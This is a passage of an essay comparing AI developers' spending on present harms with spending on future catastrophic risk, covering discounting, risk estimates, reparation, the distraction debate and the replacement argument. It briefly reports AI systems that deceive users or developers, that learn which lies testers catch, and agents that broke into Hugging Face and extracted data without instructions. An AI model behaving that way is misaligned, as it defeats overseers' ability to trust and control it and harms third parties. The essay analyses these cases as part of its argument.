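At exactly 9 in 100,000, the two programs prevent the same expected harm but spread the benefit differently. If the developer knew who the 1,000 people were, the first program would give each of them a 90% chance of escaping injury, while the second would improve the chances of each of 10 million people by 0.009 percentage points. No one in the larger group has nearly as strong a complaint as someone in the smaller one. *A Sleight of Hand* (2024) makes a similar objection to longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, arguing that they let abstract, uncertain benefits for an infinite group outweigh concrete harms to current people.

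But the catastrophe would either harm nobody or seriously harm all 10 million people, rather than injure each of them slightly. If it happened, each would have as strong a complaint as anyone in the first group. We can't name its victims in advance, but the same is true of most victims of present harm. OpenAI, for example, doesn't know which of next month's users will be in danger. Identifiability is a reason to give special weight to people who are already hurt or whom the company can identify as being in danger, but it adds little to the case for a program that will make next year's hiring tools fairer.

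Fairness is a better reason. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms to people who are already disadvantaged. They cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They also point out that some people are missing from the data altogether. In 2018, an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while one in Mozambique generated none. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker says that most people in the technology industry needn't worry about a biased algorithm denying them a job, a loan or parole. Jecker and colleagues think that this and the industry's financial interest in AI shape which dangers the industry talks about.

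They are probably right about that, but a catastrophe would likely harm disadvantaged people too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists rated 24 AI risks. For nearly all the risks, including the largest, they judged AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable. So fairness is a reason to give extra weight to worse-off people whatever kind of harm they face. This weighting can change the result but doesn't settle it in advance. If everyone the first program protects is badly off, and the company counts their injuries double and everyone else's once, the second program has to lower the risk by 18 in 100,000 instead of 9.

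### Later harm and less likely harm

When people say they discount future risk, they can mean that it is less likely or that it is further away. The calculation already includes the probability. Discounting for time is a separate step that divides a harm by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the annual rate and t is the number of years.

Shulman and Thornley describe how US agencies discount the future in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The Environmental Protection Agency uses annual rates of 2% and 3%, and the office that oversees federal regulation tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. If the catastrophe would come in ten years, a 7% rate roughly halves its weight and raises the second program's threshold from 9 to about 18 in 100,000. A 2% rate raises the threshold to about 11 in 100,000.

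The agencies discount the future because money has other uses in the meantime and because people prefer benefits sooner. The first reason is sensible if a developer can invest the money and buy more safety later, but some preparation may not be available later. The second reason is fine for someone choosing when to take a holiday, but it is much weaker when comparing effects on different people, because a broken spine in 2036 is as bad as one in 2026. A company can also count the same doubt twice, by lowering its estimate because ten-year forecasts are shaky and then applying a high discount rate for the same reason.

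Another objection to counting future harms comes from Jecker and colleagues, who argue that if AI wiped out humanity, the people who would have lived later would not be wronged, since they would never exist. Philosophers disagree about this, but the case for reducing catastrophic risk doesn't depend on it. Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations and consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing the United States under $400 billion over a decade. They assume the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Even using the government's lowest figure for the value of saving a life, discounted at 7% for ten years, they value the benefit to Americans at $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to people alive in 2025.

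Longtermists often claim far more than this, and critics have a stronger case against those claims. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to define existential risk, calculated that reducing it by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because the future could hold 10¹⁶ people. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows that this seemingly small reduction assumes a great deal. Bostrom's people are spread over a billion years, so humanity would have to survive ten million centuries. For even a one-in-100-million chance of that, the risk in each century would have to fall below about two in a million, and many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. A developer that makes AI safer today doesn't remove the other dangers or protect people in the year 50,000. When Thorstad accounts for these limits, the estimated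 value of reducing existential risk often falls by orders of magnitude.

These corrections make little difference to the two programs, because a catastrophe that injures 10 million living people within ten years is bad enough even without counting the next billion people.

### How little is known about the figure

Discounting doubles the threshold at most. Estimates of the risk itself vary by a factor of more than a thousand.

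Saeri and colleagues ran their study in three rounds, in which the specialists saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as before. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The specialists counted anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion, while the threshold in one tournament was about 800 million deaths. The table uses each estimate as the starting risk and shows what share of it the second program would have to remove.

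| Starting risk | Where the estimate comes from | Share the program must remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues' panel | 0.04% |
| 0.35% | Highest tournament figure | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | Lowest tournament figure | 90% |

A developer that believes the panel's figure needs its program to make only a very small difference, but one that believes the lowest figure needs it to solve nearly the whole problem.

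Even a reliable estimate of the starting risk wouldn't show how much a program would reduce it. The panel thought that "pragmatic" measures would lower the risk from 21.5% to 12%, but those measures were unspecified efforts by organizations and governments everywhere, and Saeri and colleagues say that the specialists may have pictured different policies. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. They find that plausible, and their own best guess is five times higher. Neither figure is an estimate of what one company's research team can do. The program could also increase the risk, for instance if a technique for controlling models made them more useful and so sped up their development. If the program had a 1% chance of lowering the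 risk by one point and a 1% chance of raising it by one point, its expected benefit would be zero.

This uncertainty may explain more of the dispute than differences in values do. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare what optimists and pessimists about AI had said on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, claims about causes made up 40% of the underlying disagreements, forecasts 26% and values 11%. Values may matter more in the present-harms dispute, because the critics who want discrimination dealt with first are not the podcast guests who doubt the danger. But the arithmetic is consistent with the uncertainty explanation, since two people who care equally about everyone can arrive at estimates on opposite sides of 9 in 100,000.

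### Irreversible harm and time to prepare

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that humanity can recover from some catastrophes but, by definition, not from an existential one. Present harms can be irreversible too, as death is for the person who dies, but they leave survivors who can learn from them. OpenAI could update ChatGPT after it had given bad answers about suicide, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to fix anything. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of the pessimists in Koçak and colleagues' comparison, makes this argument when he says that existential risks offer no second chance. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and one of the optimists, expects capabilities to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. If LeCun is right, fixing small failures as they occur is a large part of preparing for big ones.

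Preparation also takes time. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped organize that year's statement on extinction risk, cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expected AI to surpass human cognitive abilities within five to twenty years. They argued that even twenty years was little time to build international institutions, and more than three of those years have passed. They compared the problem to climate change, where governments have to deal with air pollution and current disasters while also preventing worse ones later. This is a strong objection to dealing with present harms first, because a developer that waits until they are under control may not have enough time left to prepare for later risks. The objection supports starting that preparation early, but not necessarily spending the most on it.

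Jecker and colleagues reply that AI is one existential risk among several, and that the response to it should be proportionate to those for nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. They assume that these other risks are at least as likely as AI to become existential. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk over a century at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, though they call the AI estimates the most speculative. Neither side has past cases from which to estimate these risks. The comparison matters a great deal to a government dividing its budget, but less to a developer, which can do little about drug-resistant infections and quite a lot about its own next model.

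The ethics statement in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a view that partly removes the conflict between present and future harms. On this view, the most urgent harms come from powerful states and companies that deliberately use AI for surveillance, military and other purposes, and long-term safety may depend on changing who controls the technology now. If so, some work on present harms also prepares for the future. This advice is awkward for a developer because it would have to start by giving up some of its own power.

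### The duty to repair

Most people think it matters who caused an injury, but an expected-value calculation treats all injuries alike. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that some duties arise from our own past acts. One is the duty of reparation, which AtlanticOER's *Focus on Action (and Duty)* explains as a duty to put things right, or otherwise make amends, when we have harmed or wronged someone. Erin Kelly argues in *Reparative Justice* (2018) that a person who wrongfully causes harm can be liable for repairing it, even if they weren't to blame, when an uninvolved third party is not.

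Repair also has to go to the people who were wronged. Fornaroli, in *Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them*, argues that wrongdoers can correct a wrong only by showing the victim that they take that person's moral status seriously. The women whom Grok undressed in images have a claim on xAI to take the images down, help trace copies and pay compensation. xAI might do more good by spending the money on preventing a catastrophe, but it would still owe these women that repair.

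One argument for a general priority on present harms is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that it is worse, while almost all their opponents disagree. James Rachels challenged the distinction with an example of two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath, while Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, but both men have murderous motives, so the example may not be a fair test of ordinary cases.

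Even if doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, that is no reason to put present harms first. If a developer's next model causes a catastrophe, the developer will have done harm in much the same way as it does when its current model injures someone. The stricter duty not to do harm therefore also covers work that makes its own future models safe. Research meant to protect the world from other companies' models falls under the weaker duty to prevent harm, so it has a lower priority for the developer than making its own current and future models safe.

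In the worked example, neither program covers the cost of compensating people the company has already injured. The first only prevents new injuries. Suppose the deployed model has injured 200 people through the company's fault, and compensating them would take a fifth of the safety budget. The company should pay them and then choose between the programs with what is left. An emergency could justify paying a month late, but the company could not refuse to pay because it expected the money to do more good elsewhere. This priority is much more limited than the one the objection asks for, because it ends once the company has done what it can for the people it has hurt. But it applies again to each new victim, and a developer that injures people faster than it can make amends has to fix the product or withdraw it, however much it spends on future risk.

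## Whether work on future risk takes away from work on present harm

Even a developer that compensates everyone it has injured must decide how to spend the rest of its safety budget. Many critics think worry about extinction leads companies, and everyone else, to set priorities badly. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

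The claim that work on future risk takes away from work on present harm is causal. It implies that present harm would get more attention, money, legislation or research if people worried less about extinction. Nobody can observe what would happen in that case, and trends in work on present harm are weak evidence of it. That work could grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been otherwise, or it could shrink for an unrelated reason, such as its funders having less money.

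| What people may divert | What distraction would look like | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | People worry less about bias or deepfakes after hearing about extinction | Experiments that show such warnings to some people and not to others |
| Money | Funders or companies move money from present harm to future risk | Budgets over time, from those who could have paid for either |
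| Law | Legislators drop or delay bills on present harm | Committee calendars and the accounts of legislative staff |
| Research | Researchers leave work on present harm, or never start it | Career moves and staffing inside companies |

### What headlines do to people's worries

The best evidence is about attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York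 Times so that the headlines differed only in content.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third may have been chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

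In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the P-value was 0.051, just over the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 on the same measure, with an uncorrected P-value of 0.45. That implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Headlines may distract people slightly, but there is no sign of a large effect.

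*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstates this study's findings when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A participant can rate both bias and extinction as serious concerns, but a legislative committee with time for only one full hearing has to choose between them. The experiments also tested five headlines, not months of news coverage, and nobody in them was allocating a company's staff. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

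Warnings about extinction may not take much public attention away from present harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced sustained mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argue that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harm.

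### Grants, bills and company staff

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from press articles and interviews. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harm. The reconstruction is fair, though the group isn't neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter.

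For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives dominate AI policy debates, but they also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the dangers. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. The veto suggests that fear of catastrophe had not taken over the governor's agenda. It is weaker evidence that legislators weren't distracted, because they had already spent time on the bill.

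Swoboda and colleagues also argue that attention to one kind of harm does not always take attention away from another, though they concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want to clean a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction may consider that a waste of effort.

They also cite search trends and grants from 2023 as evidence that interest in present harm persisted. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. DAIR's annual funding from Ford rose by about two thirds. But Ford already funded this kind of work, so its grants are weak evidence about donors who might have funded work on either present harm or future risk.

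The search data are mixed. From the start of 2022, after controlling for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Searches for most other topics barely changed. Prominent critics of present harms also gained Twitter followers faster during the spring of 2023 than before it. All of this could be because the public had just discovered ChatGPT.

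The best evidence that future risk distracts politicians from present harm is the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, fairness and rights. The organizers explained that existing international processes and national governments could handle the other harms better. That is a reasonable division of labour if national governments address those harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so the provisions on bias were not dropped in favour of those on catastrophic risks.

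Environmental politics is a less reassuring comparison, because people who care mainly about habitat loss do complain that climate change takes all the attention, and they may be right.

Since then, governments have continued to act against present harms, as with the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes. The states suing OpenAI over harm to young users included a demand about self-improving models in the same suits. These actions don't show what legislators would have done with more time, but they are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the claim that work on future risk distracts from present harm.

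Far less is known about whether work on future risk takes away from work on present harm inside companies. To test that, an outsider would need to see safety budgets by project and what managers turned down to pay for each one. The $10 sycophancy test that OpenAI skipped is at least suggestive evidence against it, since research on extinction can't have used up the money for the test. Managers may have been short of attention, but a product launch is more likely to have taken it than a research team studying extinction. A company could also neglect present harm without spending anything on future risk.

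### Whether companies use extinction as a diversion

Some critics go further and argue that companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from the harm they do now. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, treats this as one of three stories about corporate motives. Another is that the warnings are advertising, because they imply that a product able to kill everyone must also be able to do office work. The third is that companies want rules that only big companies can meet. Alexander calls all three "clearly false".

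One argument is that people with no AI products to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

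Alexander also shows that some company leaders held these views long before they had a company to protect. Dario Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he worked outside the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about the danger of an arms race between developers.

This is good evidence that Amodei means it. But a sincere belief can also be convenient, and a company can choose when to bring it up. In Alexander's own account of OpenAI, Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired, presented executives with a plan to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. Alexander writes that Brockman's side usually won such disputes. So people who sincerely fear extinction can write a company's warnings while people with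 other priorities decide how to use them. Even if nobody intends to divert attention, journalists may cover the warnings at the expense of other subjects.

Warning of extinction would be a poor way to divert attention from present harms, though, because frightening the public tends to invite regulation, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. OpenAI did not defend itself in the Raine case by arguing that other dangers mattered more, and California has since used the company's old warnings against it. Internal messages showing that executives brought up extinction to bury a scandal would support the claim that the warnings are a deliberate diversion. The current lawsuits may eventually produce such messages, but so far the claim has little evidence behind it.

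### Where the same work serves both

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose counting all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe. They argue for this partly by showing that many methods apply to both kinds of harm. A red team, a group that plays the part of ill-intentioned users, can test whether a model will produce hate speech or instructions for a chemical weapon, and developers can filter training data for both.

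Deception is a less obvious case. A model that conceals a failed task from a customer does present harm, and a model that conceals its aims from its developer is a standard example of future risk. Training against the first may help with the second, unless the model just learns which lies its testers catch. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers therefore consider tests of behaviour insufficient. The same problem arises with some kinds of discrimination, which depend on how a model reached its decision as well as what it decided. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model computes to reach an answer, could help with both deception and discrimination.

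Monitoring and incident reports also help with both present harm and future risk. The records that let Anthropic find a thief using Claude to extract data could help reveal an agent extracting data without instructions. A quick report from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in would have helped the victim and given researchers who study loss of control a real case to work on.

But taking down Grok's images of women and containing an agent are separate tasks, and progress on one doesn't help with the other. Most of today's victims will get nothing from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people could supervise models that know more than they do, for example by having two models argue in front of a human judge. Developers can choose projects that help with both kinds of harm where these exist, but the choice between the two programs in the previous section remains.

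### Catastrophe built up from smaller harms

The division between present harm and future risk assumes that a catastrophe would be a separate event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive view, in which an AI far more capable than people destroys or permanently cripples humanity in one overwhelming event. The paper's alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller harms that people usually classify as ethical problems build up until they pass a critical threshold.

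Vredenburgh explains the idea with financial crises. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash. This seemed harmless for a long time, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Each shock the system absorbed looked like evidence of its strength, until reserves were so low that a shock could bring down many banks together. Similarly, AI could gradually weaken political, economic and military systems that depend on one another, and an event they would once have survived could set off a collapse.

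On this view, waiting for a big accident to prompt action is a bad plan, because the system may show little sign of trouble before the tipping point. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring how resilient whole systems are, as central banks do with stress tests, though nobody has yet worked out an equivalent test for AI. Judging each release separately isn't enough either. If every release carried an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, each might pass review, but the chance of catastrophe over 100 releases would be about 10%.

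Accumulative risk gives someone worried about extinction a good reason to care about some present harms, but not all of them. Fake videos that make voters distrust every recording plausibly weaken something a society relies on. It is much less clear that a rejected job application does, but the applicant's complaint doesn't depend on whether it does. A developer that dealt with discrimination only when it might add to a catastrophe would misunderstand the objection that present harms should come first.

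### The climber and the chalk

So far it has seemed safe to assume that preventing small failures is good practice for preventing large ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that it can do the opposite. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. It would improve her grip and get her higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. In premises, the argument about AI runs:

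1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Therefore we shouldn't adopt those safety measures.

The certainty in the first premise does most of the work. Suppose a failure without the safety measure would certainly do damage D. With the measure, the first failure would do k times as much damage, but would happen only with probability q. Counting only that first failure, the measure is worth having when:

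q × k × D < D, or q < 1/k

If a later failure would be ten times as bad, safety work has to reduce the chance of one ever happening to below 10%. If q is 1, as the argument assumes, safety work loses whenever k is greater than 1.

Cappelen and colleagues expect optimists to reply that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, that perfect safety requires precision while destruction doesn't, and that a single period when safety falls behind is enough for disaster, even if safety is usually ahead. These are good reasons to doubt that q will ever reach zero, but it only needs to if k has no limit. They suggest that k may have no limit, since an AI could torture people as well as kill them, but that is weak support for a case against safety work.

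Others will reply that we can limit the harm when we fail to prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues think that mitigation faces the same difficulties, though they concede that measures which both help prevent harm and limit it might be a good idea.

A third reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. If a terrorist is going to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city, and we can save only the village, we should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the terrorist, but argue that an early AI disaster might prevent later ones.

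The argument applies to fewer present harms than it first seems to. In it, a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and ordinary mitigation is a problem only if it speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Blocking Grok from undressing people in images wouldn't obviously do that, but making a model reliable enough to sell might. A LessWrong reader also objected that the climber example is a very poor fit for a pause, the central safety measure under discussion, because a pause would leave the climber at four feet.

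In a related paper, *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest a different way for safety work to backfire. They imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, nobody is alarmed, and laboratories go on to build something more powerful. If the system had destroyed the city, the world might have banned the research. They conclude that people who believe only a ban can save humanity should be ready to use accidents to win one.

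Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who goes easy on safety in the hope of an accident uses the victims merely as a means. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that this strategy would work. The accident would have to be alarming enough to unite governments but not so bad that it was too late to act, and companies would describe a small one as a fixable glitch. There might also be no warning at all. They think that preventing minor accidents teaches people how to prevent catastrophic ones, and that mass unemployment would be a better basis for a ban. A present harm would then be the main reason governments acted on future risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing or allowing accidents, only responding forcefully when one happens. They also doubt that unemployment would lead to a ban, since the Luddites failed to stop the textile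 machines.

With that clarification, the advice is compatible with preventing every accident one can, and it doesn't excuse a developer for leaving a known fault in a product. There will probably be enough accidents anyway. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it, and the break-in has so far led to a lawsuit from California but no ban.

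## How much difference it makes if one developer stops

The replacement argument is about one developer stopping alone, unlike a ban, which would stop every developer at once. It starts from the factual claims that another developer would build the technology instead and that the outcome would then be no better. Companies tend to present these as a single claim, but they involve at least five separate quantities, and someone can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

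### The arithmetic of being replaced

Suppose a developer's activity does an amount of harm H. If the developer stopped, others would take over a share s of that activity, called the substitution rate, and each unit they took over would do r times as much harm as before. Harm of s × r × H would therefore happen anyway, so the developer's activity adds only the remainder, H − s × r × H.

Taking part also changes what other companies do. A developer can speed up the whole field by giving competitors a target to chase or ideas to copy, which adds harm A. It can also make others more careful, for example by setting a standard that they adopt, which prevents harm B. Altogether, taking part adds:

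H(1 − sr) + A − B

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose H is 100, others would take over 80% of the activity, and they would be exactly as careful. Leaving A and B at zero:

100 × (1 − 0.8 × 1) = 20

The developer adds 20 units of harm, a fifth of what someone would get by counting everything its products do. If its replacements would do half as much harm again, r is 1.5:

100 × (1 − 0.8 × 1.5) = −20

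Now taking part reduces harm by 20. But suppose the developer's presence also speeds up the field enough to do 30 units of harm:

−20 + 30 = 10

The developer is again adding harm overall, even though it is still more careful than anyone who would replace it. It would reduce harm overall only if its influence on others prevented more than 10 units.

Companies defend themselves with three versions of the replacement argument, which rest on different terms.

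| Version | Term it rests on | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It makes no difference" | s | Others take over everything, equally carefully, and A and B are zero or cancel out |
| "Better us than them" | r | r is greater than 1/s, by enough to outweigh A |
| "We can influence the rest" | B | B is greater than everything else the developer adds |

If s is 0.8, r has to be at least 1.25, meaning that replacements must be at least 1.25 times as harmful as the developer before its presence helps. If s is 0.5, they must be at least twice as harmful. A company that is only slightly more careful than its competitors can therefore increase harm by competing with them. Only the influence version of the argument could work even if nobody would replace the developer, but B would then have to exceed H and A combined.

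The result also depends on who the replacements are, because r is an average across them. Suppose the developer causes 100 units of harm. If it stopped, half its activity would go to a similar company, 30% would go to open-weight models that do twice as much harm because nobody can monitor them, and the rest would disappear. Then sr is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2, or 1.1, so taking part reduces harm by 10 units. If the 30% went to a second similar company instead, sr would be 0.8 and taking part would add 20 units.

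A developer's r can differ between kinds of harm. If xAI had withdrawn Grok's image tool in January, users who moved to a chatbot that refuses to undress people in images would have done none of this harm there, while those who moved to an undressing website would have continued.

None of this settles whether a developer that makes no difference is excused, which is a moral question.

### Someone else, but later

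The claim that someone else would build it can be true even if they would build it later or on a smaller scale. Rivals may lack the computers to serve another company's customers. According to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*, demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was so strong in spring 2026 that Anthropic itself had frequent outages. Some customers would also do less of a task, or give it up, if the best model for it disappeared.

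Timing is easier to put into numbers. If replacements take over completely, but only after L months, then over a period of T months:

s = 1 − L/T

If replacing a developer takes six months, the share of its activity that others replace, s, is 0.5 over one year and 0.9 over five years. Suppose the activity does 100 units of harm a year and the replacements are equally careful. Stopping then prevents 50 units over either period, which is half of the 100 units in one year or a tenth of the 500 in five. A developer may therefore be right that it is 90% replaceable, but stopping would still prevent every injury its products would have caused in those six months.

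Delay has a different kind of value when the harm is a single catastrophe that might happen once. If the catastrophe is just as likely six months later, the people at risk gain six months, which is worth something. They gain much more if somebody uses the time to make it less likely. Take the invented catastrophe from the comparison of two safety programs, which would seriously injure 10 million people, and suppose that each month of preparation lowers its probability by 0.01 percentage points. Six months would prevent:

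6 × 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 6,000 expected injuries

The program that fixed faults in a deployed model prevented 900. But the figure would be close to zero if nobody did useful preparation, or if the preparation needed access to the model the developer had stopped building. Delay also postpones whatever good the model would have done, and a full calculation has to subtract that. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that slowing down should mean giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a delay of fixed length.

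A developer that stops doesn't necessarily delay the frontier. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for good, the next most capable model arrives about three months later. If the company in second place stops, that model probably arrives when it would have anyway, unless the leader had been hurrying because of the competition. Katja Grace's essay in Time lists factors that distinguish AI from a classic arms race, including how others respond to one party's speed and how much going slower improves safety. The first belongs in A and the second in the value of delay, and the claim that someone else would build the models anyway accounts for neither.

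### How close the replacements are

The number of possible replacements depends on the task. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of what users did during the Fable 5 shutdown, tracked 446 models on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. Nearly any of them could probably summarize an email well enough.

For harder work the list was much shorter. In the mid-June 2026 newsletter *AI #173*, thezvi reviewed the latest results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were substantially ahead of everyone else's models. One of the two companies also had Fable 5, which was substantially better than both and which no other company had publicly matched, but nobody could use it that week.

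Many customers didn't need that model. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) cites spending data from 70,000 companies that use the payments firm Ramp. More than two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of their spending on Anthropic's tools. Analysts and investors attribute this to its price and to older models being good enough for most business work. This is good evidence that s is high for ordinary office use. It is much weaker evidence about the most dangerous uses, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, where a small lead in ability may matter a lot.

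It is hard to say how many months behind the open-weight and Chinese models are. *Quantitative Analysis* collects favourable verdicts on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, including investor David Sacks's description of it as "just a tick below Opus 4.8". According to Fortune (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that one cybersecurity research firm thought GLM-5.2 had equalled Anthropic's Mythos. But Thorbecke writes in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that the gap between the best Chinese and American models had been widening in 2026.

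These can all be true, because a model may catch up at finding bugs while falling further behind on something else. A lag of "six months" is always measured on a particular test, and a company that cites such a lag to argue that it is replaceable should name the test.

A deeper problem with measuring s by watching competitors is that they may be moving fast because the developer is there, whereas s, the substitution rate, depends on what they would do if it were gone. *Investor and Informant*, published in the newsletter aicentral (2026), claims that several leading Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, trained their models heavily on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation. If that is right, the models that look most ready to replace Claude are partly a product of it, and their successors would improve more slowly without it, so an estimate of s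 based on the laboratories' current speed will be too high.

Ideas spread from one developer to another. In 2018 Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI published the first GPT model, when it was far from obvious that predicting the next word would prove so useful. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind. That gap shows how quickly a good laboratory can follow once it knows that an approach works, but not how long it would have taken to find the approach without that example, which might have been another month or several years.

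EleutherAI made a similar argument about GPT-3, saying that most of the damage was done once OpenAI had described the model. This implies that a developer is far more replaceable after it publishes a breakthrough than before. A small team might have delayed the field more by keeping a breakthrough secret in 2018 than a large company could by closing today, though nobody can test this. A company deciding now whether to stop can affect only its next breakthrough, because it cannot take back those it has already made public.

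### Eighteen days without Fable 5

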